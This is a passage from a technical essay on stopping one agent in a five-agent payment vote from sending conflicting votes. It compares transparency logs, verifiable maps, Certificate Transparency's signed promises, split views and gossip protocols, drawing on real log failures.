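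The agents therefore need a rule that the first entry under a number counts and later ones are void. To apply it, C must know that none of the entries d0 to d4 is a vote by E under number 7. The proof for d5 does not show this, because it represents those entries only by the hashes N03 and L4. C could ask the operator to search for earlier entries, but Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out that a log cannot prove that a search returned every match. The keyserver has the same limitation, because its proof shows that a key is in the log but not that it is the latest one for that address.

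The agents have an easier task than the keyserver's users, who must keep checking that a key is the latest because somebody may register a newer one at any time. C has to establish only once that no earlier vote 7 exists, because nobody can later insert an entry before position 5.

### Reading everything or relying on monitors

C can settle the question by reading the log itself. It downloads the entries, recomputes the root from all of them and compares it with the checkpoint, which exposes any omission. A program already does this for the Go Checksum Database, Google's log of hashes for software modules written in the programming language Go. Each version of a module should have exactly one hash, so the program copies all entries into a local database, keeps fetching new ones, and looks for any module version that appears twice.

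Five agents can do this with few resources. If an entry takes 150 bytes including its signature, a thousand decisions with five votes each fill 750 kilobytes. Each agent can also keep a table of the numbers it has already seen, which reveals the duplicate vote before C acts. A shared log with a billion entries would take up 150 gigabytes, which is too much to require every participant to store.

The agents could instead leave the reading to monitors, which check all entries for wrong or conflicting ones. How much an outsider can detect depends on the kind of entry. Transparency.dev notes that only the owner of a domain can tell whether a certificate for it is genuine, while anybody can see that a module version has two hashes. Duplicate votes are just as easy to spot, so any outsider could run the monitor without knowing anything about the payment. But if C acts as soon as it has an inclusion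 proof, the monitor may find E's second vote only after the money has gone. C can avoid this by waiting for the monitor's approval, but it then depends on the monitor being honest and available.

A small group can also give each agent its own log and use the position in the log as the statement number, much as A2M does inside a chip. The tree under a given root has only one entry at position 7, so the inclusion proof alone rules out a second vote there in that version of the log. Each agent then needs a separate series of checkpoints, which would be manageable for five agents, but a service with a million would be better off with a single structure for all of them.

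### Verifiable maps

One such structure is a verifiable map, which assigns each key at most one value and supports proofs of what that value is, or that there is none. A "key" here is whatever one looks up, such as the pair (E, 7). *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) used a map to publish the encryption keys of a messaging service's users.

Their map is a Merkle prefix tree, in which the key determines where the value goes. The operator turns (E, 7) into a string of bits called the index. A search starts at the root and goes right for each 1 and left for each 0 until it reaches an entry or an empty place, so an index that begins with 101 leads right, left and then right. An inclusion proof consists of the entry and the neighbouring hashes on the way back up to the root. To prove absence, the operator shows that the path ends in an empty place or at an entry with a different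 index. The hash of each endpoint includes its location, so the operator cannot present the same endpoint elsewhere in the tree.

Under one root, (E, 7) can therefore have only one value, and C can check that value with one short proof. C can also get a proof that the map has no value for (E, 7), which an inclusion proof from an ordinary log cannot show. C then knows that E had not logged a vote when the operator signed that root, but not whether E was silent or the operator refused the entry.

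The map can still change between one root and the next. The operator could publish a root with "approve" under (E, 7), wait until A has checked it and released the money, and then publish another with "reject" for C. Melara and colleagues include the hash of the previous signed root in each new one, which fixes the order of the versions but does not prevent the operator from changing a value. They rely on every user's device to look up its owner's key regularly and raise an alarm if the key is wrong.

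That protection fails for the payment vote because E owns the entry and wants the two values to differ. Someone other than the owner has to check that nobody replaces a value.

*Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft internet standard, combines both kinds of tree to make this check possible. Its prefix tree stores a value for each pair of user name and version number, which corresponds closely to an agent and a statement number. When a user changes keys, they get a new version number, and the old pair keeps its value. Each time the prefix tree changes, the operator appends the new root and the time to an ordinary append-only log. The log keeps a permanent sequence of maps, each of which is easy to search because it is stored as a prefix tree.

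An outside auditor then checks every change. For each update, the operator sends the auditor the list of new pairs, with proofs that none of them had a value in the previous tree. The auditor checks that no pair occurs twice in the list, recomputes the old and new roots, and signs the result. But the draft also permits removals, and lets the operator remove and re-add a pair in the same update if the old value had been public for some time. For votes, the auditor would need a rule that forbids removals, or E could eventually get a second vote under number 7.

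Google describes another way to connect a log and a map. The log lists operations, and the operator fills the map by carrying them out in order. If the rule is to ignore any operation on a key that already has a value, the map will automatically satisfy the first-entry rule, and anyone can check the map's root by replaying the log.

Both designs still need somebody to go through all the changes. What they save is work for the recipients:

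| Remedy | What C fetches for E's vote | When C or others find a second vote 7 | Who goes through all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log | All entries before E's | Before C acts | Every agent |
| Rely on monitors | One inclusion proof | Possibly after C has acted | At least one honest monitor |
| Verifiable map | One lookup proof | Before C acts, if an auditor has approved the root | At least one honest auditor |

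Maps of this kind already work at large scale. Meta (2023) introduced one for WhatsApp, with a public audit record. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger's map has billions of entries and gains hundreds of thousands in each update, with the internet company Cloudflare as auditor. The messaging app Signal followed in August 2026. Its users need a contact's latest key, so the client has to find where in the log the key last changed. *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* (Yen, 2026) reports that a search through a billion log entries examines at most 30 of them. Agents who already know that the payment vote is number 7 can look up that entry directly.

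The delay depends mainly on how often the operator publishes a new root. Messenger does so about every two minutes. Melara and colleagues planned for once an hour, although their test server took only 2.6 seconds on average to add 1,000 entries to a directory of 10 million. They let the provider sign a promise to include a new user's key in the next version, so that the user would not have to wait. Such promises do not prevent equivocation, as the CONIKS project acknowledges in its list of open problems. For five agents, an ordinary log with a checkpoint every second and a full copy on each machine seems simpler and faster than a map. A map becomes worthwhile when many groups share one log.

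### Hiding what the log contains

If the log contains the votes themselves, E can no longer choose who learns its vote. C can read "approve" in the log even if E sent it only to A and B, which brings the guarantee closer to strong non-equivocation. But everybody else can read it too, and the five companies may not want to publish how their agents decide about payments.

A plain hash does little to hide the vote, because there are only two possible votes and an outsider can hash "approve" and "reject" to see which one matches. E can prevent this by hashing the vote together with a long random number and sending that number to the other agents along with the vote. Cryptographers call such a hash a commitment. Outsiders cannot guess the vote from it, and E cannot later produce a different vote that fits the same hash. But E regains some control over who can read the vote. If it doesn't send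 C the random number, C can see that a vote exists but cannot read it until A or B passes the number on.

The names in the log can also be sensitive. Valsorda did not want his log to reveal the email addresses of all users, and hashing them would have let attackers test long lists of likely addresses on their own machines. He used a verifiable random function instead. Only the server, which holds the private key, can compute the function's output for an address, but anybody with the public key can check a proof that the output is correct. An attacker has to query the server about each address, and the server can limit the number of queries. For the agents, the function would take (E, 7) as input, so the log would not reveal which agent had made a statement.

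This function must have exactly one valid output for each input. Otherwise, Melara and colleagues explain, the operator could store several values for one user at different places in the tree, each with a valid proof. They therefore ruled out some common signature schemes, in which the signer picks a random number each time. With a single output, a monitor can see duplicates even without knowing whose they are. For example, two votes by E under number 7 appear as two entries with the same unreadable label.

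An append-only log also keeps whatever a participant writes into it. Valsorda worried that somebody could put an offensive message in his log disguised as a public key, so the server hashes each key before logging it and stores the original elsewhere. The operator must not lose the originals, because a lost key looks the same as a false key that the operator refuses to show. If a user wants to leave, the server stops answering queries about their address. The entry remains, but newcomers can no longer connect it with the person.

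Some designers avoid public logs for longer records. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VCT* that public auditing does not suit conversations with language models, because these are private and users expect to be able to delete them. In their system, the user and the provider both sign a Merkle root covering all the user's conversations, and the user's devices compare these roots with each other. The proofs and signatures add 0.9 percent to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text. The system protects the user against the provider, but outsiders can see only what the user or provider shows them. Agents from five companies would have to share their roots with each other before they could detect conflicting statements.

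### One operator, two trees

All the remedies so far assume that the agents are looking at the same log. The operator can break this assumption by equivocating itself, which is known as a split view. Suppose the first seven entries are ordinary and E submits two different votes for the eighth place. The operator builds two trees:

L7 = h(0 ‖ (E, 7, h("approve"))), which leads to R8
L7′ = h(0 ‖ (E, 7, h("reject"))), which leads to R8′

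The operator signs a checkpoint for each root and shows R8 to A and B, and R8′ to C. The inclusion proof for the last entry is [L6, N45, N03] in both trees, because they differ only in that entry. Both trees also correctly extend the four-entry log. The consistency proof is N47 for R8 and a different hash, N47′, for R8′. If A and C download all the entries, each finds only one vote by E under number 7. A verifiable map has the same weakness, because the operator can sign two maps.

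Laurie and colleagues acknowledge in the Certificate Transparency standard that a log can evade auditing by showing clients different views, so clients have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies to other documents.

A log thus moves the problem from many agents to one operator. This is still an improvement, because E can no longer split the group without the operator's help. If the agents sign their votes, the operator can't split the group alone either, since it can't forge a second vote from an honest agent. It can still hide or refuse entries. The agents only have to watch the operator instead of each other, and they can choose one that has no stake in the payment. If D's company ran the log, D and E would again be enough to split the group. With an honest operator, the log can serve as the trusted component that a group of 2f + 1 needs when delays have no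 limit, although no vote would go through while the operator is offline.

A split view is also hard to maintain because, as Melara and colleagues point out, the operator has to keep the two versions apart forever. If C ever sees a later checkpoint from A's version and asks for a consistency proof from R8, the operator cannot produce one. Two signed checkpoints with the same size but different roots are proof of equivocation that anybody can verify.

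To use this, agents have to remember the checkpoints they have seen. McMillion and Linker warn that users who store nothing generally gain little over checking the operator's signature. They also conclude that users need at least one communication channel, even a very slow one, that the operator cannot cut. Users can compare checkpoints over such a channel, and outside parties can do part of this work by countersigning a log's checkpoints.

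Signal's clients require countersignatures from all three auditors, run by Signal itself, Cloudflare and the security company Trail of Bits, showing that each approved the log's history within the past seven days. Each auditor signs only one version, so Trail of Bits (2026) estimates that a fully malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before users see warnings. That limit may be acceptable for encryption keys, which people use for months. But the five agents would need the countersignatures on the checkpoint that contains E's vote before any of them releases the money.

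## Signed promises of logging in Certificate Transparency

In Certificate Transparency, a browser accepts a website's certificate because log operators have signed a promise to publish it later. Hardly anyone waits for proof that they have published it. The system has run since 2013, so there is evidence of what happens when people act on such promises.

### Web certificates and why browsers want them logged

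When a browser connects to example.com, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to that name. Certificate authorities (CAs) sign these statements after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers trust hundreds of CAs, and any of them can sign a certificate for any site. If a CA signs a second certificate for example.com containing an impostor's key, some visitors get the owner's key and others get the impostor's. Before public logs existed, the owner was unlikely to find out.

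Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* traces the project to an attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in July 2011. The intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, and somebody used them to intercept traffic from Iran. Google opened the first log in March 2013. Chrome requires logging for certificates issued since May 2018, and Apple followed that October. In 2017, the logs led to the discovery that Symantec, then a CA, had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and all the major platforms stopped trusting it.

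### From request to certificate

A website gets its certificate as follows:

1. The CA checks the applicant and draws up a pre-certificate, which contains the same information as the final certificate but which browsers do not accept.
2. The CA sends it to several logs.
3. Each log's server immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a signature over the certificate's contents and the time. It commits the operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay (MMD).
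4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and hands it to the site.
5. A visitor's browser checks the CA's signature and the signatures on the SCTs, and then connects.
6. Before the MMD runs out, each operator adds the entry to its Merkle tree and signs a checkpoint that covers it. Monitors download the new entries and warn site owners about certificates they did not request.

Steps 5 and 6 can happen in either order, so a browser may rely on a certificate that no monitor has seen. Eric Rescorla explains why in *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023). If each log signed one tree a day and CAs waited for the proof, a site would wait twelve hours on average for a certificate, and up to a day. CAs normally issue certificates in seconds, and a site whose certificate has just expired can't stay offline overnight. Promises also meant websites did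 not have to change anything, because the SCTs are embedded in the certificate.

Browsers could still ask for an inclusion proof afterwards, but the log operator would then learn which sites each user visits. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) examined the major browsers and found that none checks inclusion itself.

The MMD has traditionally been 24 hours, which is still Chrome's limit for logs built to the original 2013 standard. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets a limit of one minute for the newer static logs. Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for certificates valid for up to 180 days and from three for longer-lived ones, and the logs must have at least two independent operators. Until 2022, one of the logs had to be Google's own. O'Brien (2022) announced the end of that rule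 in *Chrome CT Policy Update*. Chrome stops enforcing its requirements if it has not received a fresh list of accepted logs for 70 days, so that people with outdated browsers can still reach sites that use new logs.

According to DigiCert, a large CA, Google's separate rules for CAs now require them to log every public certificate in at least one log, and DigiCert's customers have been unable to opt out since June 2026.

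### A certificate that nobody publishes

Suppose a dishonest CA signs a certificate for example.com containing an attacker's public key, and two dishonest log operators sign SCTs for it but never add it to their trees. Every signature the victim's browser checks is valid, so the browser connects to the attacker. Monitors download both trees without finding the certificate, and every consistency proof they request is correct. The operators have equivocated by promising the browser that the certificate would be in their logs and giving everyone else logs without it. This does not require a split view, because each operator can show everyone the same tree.

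A browser that requires proofs for older certificates would not stop this attack. As Rescorla points out, the CA and the operators choose the timestamps, so they can make every false certificate look as if its deadline has not passed.

Treitz modelled the system in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that there are none. The goal was accountability, meaning that whenever a browser accepts a false certificate, the evidence identifies everyone responsible and nobody else. Tamarin proved that ordinary Certificate Transparency achieves this against dishonest CAs if the logs and the monitor are honest. With dishonest logs, it found a counterexample in which the log operator hides the certificate's entry and the monitor has no evidence against the CA.

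The attacker can also choose which operators to involve. Treitz counts seven that Chrome accepts, and since two promises are enough for a short-lived certificate, at least six of the seven must refuse to collude. Seven agents using Bracha's echo protocol can tolerate two dishonest members. The attacker also needs a dishonest CA, so the web is somewhat safer than this comparison suggests.

### The countersignature argument

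Rescorla concludes that when browsers accept a log's promises without proof, the log is only a countersigner. Its signature means the operator has seen the certificate, and a browser that trusts it gains nothing from the Merkle tree. Operators could countersign certificates and publish them as plain lists, which would give users about the same security with much simpler software. He regards the tree as a lot of extra work to prepare for a future in which browsers do check proofs. The standard still describes the logs as untrusted, which he calls wishful thinking.

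He thinks the logs still have some use. Many bad certificates come from CAs' mistakes, which nobody tries to hide, and an attacker who has to recruit two log operators has a harder task than one who needs only a CA.

Emily Stark of Chrome and Ryan Hurst, formerly of Google, objected that he had overlooked Chrome's auditing, and he revised the article on 25 December 2023. Chrome's auditing depends on the user's setting for Safe Browsing, the browser's protection against dangerous sites. With the default setting, the browser occasionally picks an SCT and sends Google a query that matches several certificates, so Google cannot tell exactly which one the user saw. If Google should have a record of the SCT but doesn't, the browser uploads the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name. With enhanced protection, it uploads these details for every connection it picks. If the user has turned Safe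 Browsing off, Chrome does no auditing.

Lehmkuhl (2024), in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*, asked how often Chrome checks logs' signed promises (SCTs). Chris Thompson of the Chrome team replied that the browser samples one connection in 10,000, that most users make few audits or none, and that a browser on the default setting can send at most three reports in its lifetime. The checks had nevertheless caught certificates missing from the Sabre 2025h1 log.

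Treitz gives a formula for the chance of catching an attacker. If a browser audits each false certificate with probability p, and the attacker presents n of them, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1/10,000, an attacker who intercepts one connection has a 0.01% risk of detection. The risk rises to about 10% for a thousand connections and 63% for ten thousand. The real figures are lower because only Chrome audits, Chrome skips some SCTs it has already considered, and an attacker who controls the victim's network may be able to block the report. Joe DeBlasio, also of Chrome, told Lehmkuhl that in his own view the auditor is ineffective against targeted attacks but works well for finding logs that misbehave by accident.

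Auditing also moves the trust to Google, which runs the only service that receives these reports. Treitz proves that if the auditor is honest, it no longer matters whether the logs are honest about audited certificates. A dishonest auditor could ignore a false certificate it received, and nobody could prove that it had received it. Treitz sketches a remedy in which the auditor signs a receipt for each report, so that the site's owner can later prove what the auditor knew.

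The Chrome engineers' reply seems convincing for attacks on tens of thousands of people. But Rescorla's description still holds for a single targeted user, because that user's safety depends on the signers being honest.

### Twenty-three log failures

*Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* lists the known failures from 2016 to 2025. Andrew Ayer, who wrote it, runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter and discovered some of them himself.

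| Failure | Cases | Cases that ended the log |
|---|---|---|
| Operator never added a promised certificate | 6 | 6 |
| Operator added certificates after the MMD | 5 | 0 |
| Outage of several days | 5 | 3 |
| Inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Lost data | 1 | 1 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Compromised private key | 1 | 1 |

The inconsistent checkpoints come closest to a split view. Sleevi (2016) announced in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that Chrome would drop the Spanish CA Izenpe's log because the log had presented two conflicting trees. Izenpe had used the same signing key for its real log and a test log. A year later, the CA Venafi's log server restarted from an outdated backup and signed a checkpoint that did not match its earlier ones. According to *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, the company noticed and stopped the server within three minutes, but nine monitors had already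 received the bad checkpoint. Ayer (2020) reported another case in *Trust Asia 2021 has produced inconsistent STHs*, with the checkpoints about two hours apart. He later attributed this failure to a test log that its operator had connected to the production system.

Monitors can find very small discrepancies. In June 2021, Cert Spotter computed the root for the first 65,569,149 entries of the Yeti 2022 log, and it did not match the signed checkpoint. Ayer found the cause by flipping the bits in one entry's hash one at a time until the result fitted the tree (*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, agwa.name, 2021). A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably changed that bit. The operator couldn't repair the log because it had already signed the wrong root. Existing certificates kept working, since browsers still count a retired log's older SCTs as long as at least one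 other SCT comes from a log in good standing.

Ayer's list contains no deliberate split view, and he does not attribute any of the 23 failures to a dishonest operator. The causes of four are unknown, but he suspects that the software accepted certificates faster than it could add them to the tree. He attributes only one case, the 2020 key compromise, to a security breach.

This is good evidence that operators have not been showing conflicting trees to the large monitors. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes Google's own monitor, which checks inclusion and consistency almost continuously. The evidence that individuals have not been attacked is much weaker. Browsers do not fetch checkpoints, so an attacker has no reason to prepare a second tree for them, and an unpublished certificate used against a few people would probably leave traces only on their devices.

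Intent is also hard to establish from outside. An operator who split its log on purpose could blame a test server, and the conflicting signatures would look just like Izenpe's. Chrome therefore responds to nearly every log incident as if it were intentional, according to its notice *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*.

 states that Chrome responds to nearly every log incident as if it were intentional.

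Sometimes only a log's operator and the CAs that submit certificates know whether the log sent out a promise. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) found entries that an operator had apparently added too late. The operator replied that it had never sent out the promises for them, and Chrome's deadline applies only to promises that a log has issued.

Even an honest log helps only if the right person reads it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the CA Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses without permission. The first dated from February 2024, and Cloudflare learned of them about eighteen months later, when outsiders reported them.

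### Static logs and shorter promises

A static log is cheaper to run because it stores its tree in fixed files that an ordinary file server can deliver. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) puts the cost of the first one, Tuscolo, at about $10,000 a year. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA, decided to move entirely to this design, and *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) scheduled its older logs to shut down in February 2026. Chrome at first accepted static logs only alongside a log of the older design. *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed ending that condition in mid-March 2026 at the earliest.

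A static log's SCT includes the entry's position in the log, so the operator must fix the order of entries before signing. The operator could still sign first and publish the tree later, which is why DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, limited the delay to one minute instead of zero. Ayer recommends that operators return an SCT only after they have signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the entry. The operator has then already included the entry when it returns the SCT, so a crash or an overloaded server can't make it break its promise. He estimates that this rule, together with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

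A dishonest operator can still sign an SCT with an invented position, and the browser will accept it. But anyone who obtains that SCT can look up the position a minute later and find a different entry there, or none. With the older logs, they might have to wait a day before they could accuse the operator.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

*Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft internet standard, goes back to proofs. In the July 2026 version, Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, have each CA keep its own log and create the certificate from it:

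1. The CA checks the applicant and adds an entry with the site's name and a hash of its public key to the log.
2. It signs a checkpoint, and also the root of a smaller tree that covers only recent entries.
3. Independent cosigners check that the log has only grown, and sign as well.
4. The CA assembles the certificate from the site's details, an inclusion proof and these signatures.

The browser checks the proof itself. It does not have to contact the log, so the operator learns nothing about the user's browsing.

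The old objection to proofs was that they required waiting for the next tree. Here only the CA adds entries, so it can process them in small batches and sign a new root whenever a batch is ready. In the discussion thread *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, Benjamin (2025) gives one second as an example of how long a CA might need. If an entry gets stuck for a minute, the site receives its certificate a minute late, whereas in today's system the same fault could leave a valid certificate in circulation that is invisible to monitors.

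The change also saves space. A signature designed to resist quantum computers takes 2,420 bytes in one common scheme, compared with 64 bytes in a current one. Two SCTs and the CA's signature would therefore add 7,260 bytes to every connection. The draft lets browsers download selected roots, called landmarks, in advance. Once a landmark covers a site's entry, the site can send a certificate with an inclusion proof and no signatures.

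Ben Laurie, a co-author of the Certificate Transparency standard, objected in the same thread that a CA could not issue anything while its log was down. He preferred to let CAs use several cheap, unreliable logs. David Benjamin answered that other parties can mirror the log and serve its readers, which leaves the CA with the easier job of keeping its entries in one consistent order. Another participant noted that a CA could run more than one log.

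A dishonest CA can still sign two versions of its log, but browsers accept a version only if enough cosigners have signed it. Rescorla wrote that an earlier proposal for such certificates rested on the same trust as the existing system. The new draft also relies on trusted signers, but they now sign a log that already contains the entry.

### Promises in the payment vote

The five agents could copy the older arrangement and count any vote that arrives with an operator's signed promise to log it, which would let them act within a second. But if the operator's servers sign promises before they settle the order of entries, even an honest operator could give E one promise for "approve" under number 7 and another for "reject". The group would split as before, and nobody would notice until the operator published both entries, which could be a day after the payment with a 24-hour MMD.

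If the operator colludes with E, it can leave "reject" out of the log. C would find the entry missing after the deadline and could use the signed promise as evidence against the operator. Unlike browser users, the agents have no reason to hide from the operator which votes they are checking, and there are few enough votes to check them all. They should do so rather than sample at Chrome's rate, which would give three honest agents only a 0.03% chance of auditing a given false promise. However, checking every vote does not expose a split view.

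An honest operator can prevent the conflict without a tree by keeping a table of the numbers each agent has used and countersigning only the first vote under each number, much as a trinket does inside E's machine. This is Rescorla's countersigner, and it is enough for agents who fully trust the operator. Agents who do not trust the operator need the proof before they pay, and some assurance that other agents see the same log.

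Accepting a promise instead of waiting for an inclusion proof saves the agents only about a second with a log like Valsorda's keyserver, which signs a checkpoint every second. A promise is more useful for steps the agents can undo. For example, they could reserve the money as soon as they have promises for three approvals, and release it after checking the proofs and comparing checkpoints.

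## Gossip between clients and monitors

An operator that signs two versions of a log can go undetected only while nobody sees both. In gossip, readers compare the checkpoints the operator gave them. Gossip needs no special hardware and sends little data, since a Certificate Transparency checkpoint is about 240 bytes, but readers need a way to reach each other.

### Comparing two checkpoints

In the split view described earlier, the operator signed R8 for A and B and R8′ for C. If A and C compare these checkpoints, the two signatures prove the operator's misconduct.

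Suppose instead that C has moved on to a checkpoint for ten entries, with root R10′. A then asks the operator for a consistency proof from R8 to R10′, which the operator cannot produce. But an operator that sends nothing or a wrong proof has not signed anything incriminating. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) points out that A has no tangible evidence in this case, so others have to question the log themselves. The paper's programs immediately pass on a pair of contradictory checkpoints, but they repeat a warning about an unresponsive log only after confirming it.

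Agents that keep a full copy of the log can do better. C can compute R8′ from its own copy and show that

R10′ = h(1 ‖ R8′ ‖ N89)

where N89 covers the two newest entries. The first eight entries under R10′ therefore have the root R8′, although the operator also signed R8 for the first eight. Anyone can check this from the two signed checkpoints and the two hashes, and the operator doesn't have to cooperate.

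Another option is to stop the log from growing during the comparison. Xing and colleagues' system for chat records suspends the user's conversations with the model while the user's devices exchange their latest signed roots.

### Fork consistency

Researchers had studied split views in file servers before transparency logs existed. *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) defined a guarantee called fork consistency. Under this guarantee, if the server hides even one of a user's changes from another user, those two users will never again see each other's changes. The paper proved that the file system SUNDR offers this guarantee whether or not the server follows the protocol. Li, Krohn and colleagues built SUNDR and found, in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (2004), that its speed was comparable to that of NFS, a common network file system.

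The guarantee works because users sign each change together with a summary of the history they have seen. If the server hides A's change from C, the summary C signs with the next change will omit it, and A's program will reject C's change. From then on, the server has to hide each user's new changes from the other. Colleagues who work on the same files will soon notice that they no longer see each other's edits, and they can confirm it with a phone call.

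A log of votes does not automatically have this property. An operator with two trees can copy A's next vote into both of them, because A's signature covers only the vote. C would keep seeing votes from A and suspect nothing. The agents can fix this by including their latest checkpoint in everything they sign. A's vote number 8 would then contain R8, which does not fit C's tree, so the operator would have to withhold all later votes by A and B from C. C would notice at the next decision that A and B had gone silent, but by then they would already have released the first payment.

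### How many comparisons expose a split view

Let p be the fraction of readers who see the false version. If two readers chosen at random compare checkpoints, they expose the split when exactly one of them has the false version, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). After m independent comparisons,

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − 2p(1 − p))ᵐ

| Readers who see the false version | Chance per comparison | Comparisons for a 95% chance |
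|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.98% | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

These totals are for all readers combined. If a billion readers each started one comparison a day, they would make 1.5 million comparisons in about two minutes, so gossip on that scale would be very effective against attacks on thousands of people. Once someone has proof, it also spreads quickly. *HyphaeDB* (2026), a proposal for shared memory among AI agents, cites the standard result that gossip reaches all N members in a number of rounds proportional to log N. If the number of informed readers doubles each round, a million readers will know after 20 rounds.

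The formula assumes that readers meet at random, but an attacker can choose victims who rarely meet anyone else. If all of a victim's connections run through the attacker's network, the attacker controls every partner the victim compares with, so no number of comparisons will expose the split.

With only ten pairs among the five agents, every pair can compare checkpoints rather than rely on chance encounters. Among the honest agents, a comparison between A and C or between B and C would expose the split. Comparisons with D or E are useless because those two can confirm whatever checkpoint the other agent already has.

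### Carrying checkpoints across the web

Browsers do not normally contact each other, so Chuat and colleagues used websites to pass checkpoints between them. A browser sends its newest checkpoint with a page request, and the site returns the one it holds. If the sizes differ, both ask the log for a consistency proof and keep only the larger checkpoint. They can safely discard the smaller one because any fork it would reveal can also be found with the larger. In a second version, each message contains two checkpoints and the proof that connects them, so the recipient seldom has to contact the log.

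A simulation covered a year of web traffic in 112 countries, with a log that issued a checkpoint every two hours. About 2.5 million browsers, 0.1% of the total, gossiped through 287 popular sites.

| Setup | Browsers with a checkpoint from the last 24 hours | Extra log requests per connection |
|---|---|---|
| No gossip, and each certificate checked once | under 22% | none |
| Checkpoints only | 74% | 8.58% |
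| Checkpoints with proofs | 70% | 0.0058% |

Even with google.com as the only participating site, the two gossip protocols reached 67% and 64%. These figures measure how widely fresh checkpoints spread and, as Chuat and colleagues acknowledge, are only indirect evidence of how well the protocols would detect an attack.

*Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes a design that spares browsers this work. Routers and other network equipment copy the unencrypted checkpoints that pass through them, and a separate program asks the log to prove that all these checkpoints are consistent. The program connects through an anonymity network such as Tor so that the log's operator cannot tell which equipment is collecting checkpoints and route an attack around it. A prototype on a programmable network card kept up with traffic of 10 gigabits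 per second.

To estimate how many people this would protect, they measured the routes from about 3,500 networks to two servers. If 32 of the largest networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of clients for a log on Google's servers and 58.1% for one hosted by NORDUnet, which connects Nordic universities. Google's figure is lower because its servers are closer to most users, so fewer networks lie on the way. The routes hardly changed over the weeks of measurement, so a client that starts out unprotected tends to stay that way, however often it fetches a checkpoint. The design also needs logs that send checkpoints unencrypted. The most practical source was an experimental service that ran over DNS, the internet's address directory, but Chrome seems to have given up its plans to use it.

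### Why browsers never adopted gossip

The original Certificate Transparency standard called for all clients to gossip but left the method to a later document. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) was a draft of that document for the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards. The IETF abandoned the effort, and Rescorla, writing in Educated Guesswork, knows of no browser that ever implemented gossip. *SoK* (2023), a survey of transparency logs, also found that gossip was not widespread.

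Rescorla's main explanation is that browsers have no obvious way to find and contact each other. Privacy also made gossip harder, because a log's signed promise names a certificate, and sharing it reveals which site the user visited. Even a checkpoint can identify someone, because a log could issue a unique one to a single user and then watch for it on other sites. Nordberg and colleagues therefore wanted browsers to gossip only about recent checkpoints, and only from logs that issue them infrequently. Their storage estimate allows for 336 current checkpoints per log. A log that signs a new one every second, like Valsorda's keyserver, would reach that number in under six minutes.

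*Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, a design document by Sleevi and Messeri (2015), describes a simpler solution for Google's own browser. Google would send all Chrome users the same checkpoints through signed software updates, so they would not need to compare them. An attacker who took over the update channel could give people different checkpoints, but could just as easily change the browser itself. That seems a fair argument for Chrome users, who have to trust Google's updates anyway. The solution would not suit five companies that have no trusted software supplier in common.

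Gossip would not have solved Certificate Transparency's biggest problem. Treitz found that it cannot remove the need for honest logs. An operator that breaks its promise to log a certificate can still show everyone the same tree, so comparing checkpoints does not reveal the omission.

Gossip is much easier among monitors, because they know each other and have no browsing history to protect. Ayer's company SSLMate opened the world's second collection point for checkpoints in March 2017. According to his website, agwa.name, the company also released ct-honeybee, a small program that volunteers run on devices in many countries. The program fetches each log's current checkpoint and uploads it. This can expose a log that shows one country a different tree, but an attacker who targets one person's browser can still send the normal checkpoint to the volunteers' devices.

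### Gossip between agents

Most of these obstacles disappear for the five agents. They already know each other's addresses and keys and send each other their votes, so they only have to attach a checkpoint. Privacy also matters less. Nordberg and colleagues noted that web crawlers and robots may not need privacy protection, although a crawler's path through the web can be sensitive too. In Apple's iMessage, clients that already exchange messages also compare what the key directory has shown them, which Rescorla considers much more natural than gossip between browsers.

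Agents with such channels don't need a log operator. *2P-BFT-Log* (Lavoie, 2023) gives each author a separate log in which every message contains the hash of the author's previous one. E forks its log if it signs two messages with the same predecessor. In older peer-to-peer systems, a machine that had received one branch treated the other as invalid, so A and C would have stayed on different branches permanently.

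In Lavoie's design, a log grows normally until somebody finds a fork. The two conflicting messages then serve as proof, and each machine that receives them cuts the log back to the last message before the fork and accepts nothing more from that author. If there are several forks, the machines cut the log at the earliest one. They all end up with the same log, regardless of the order in which they received the proofs. In the payment case, A, B and C would all eventually have E's log ending at number 6.

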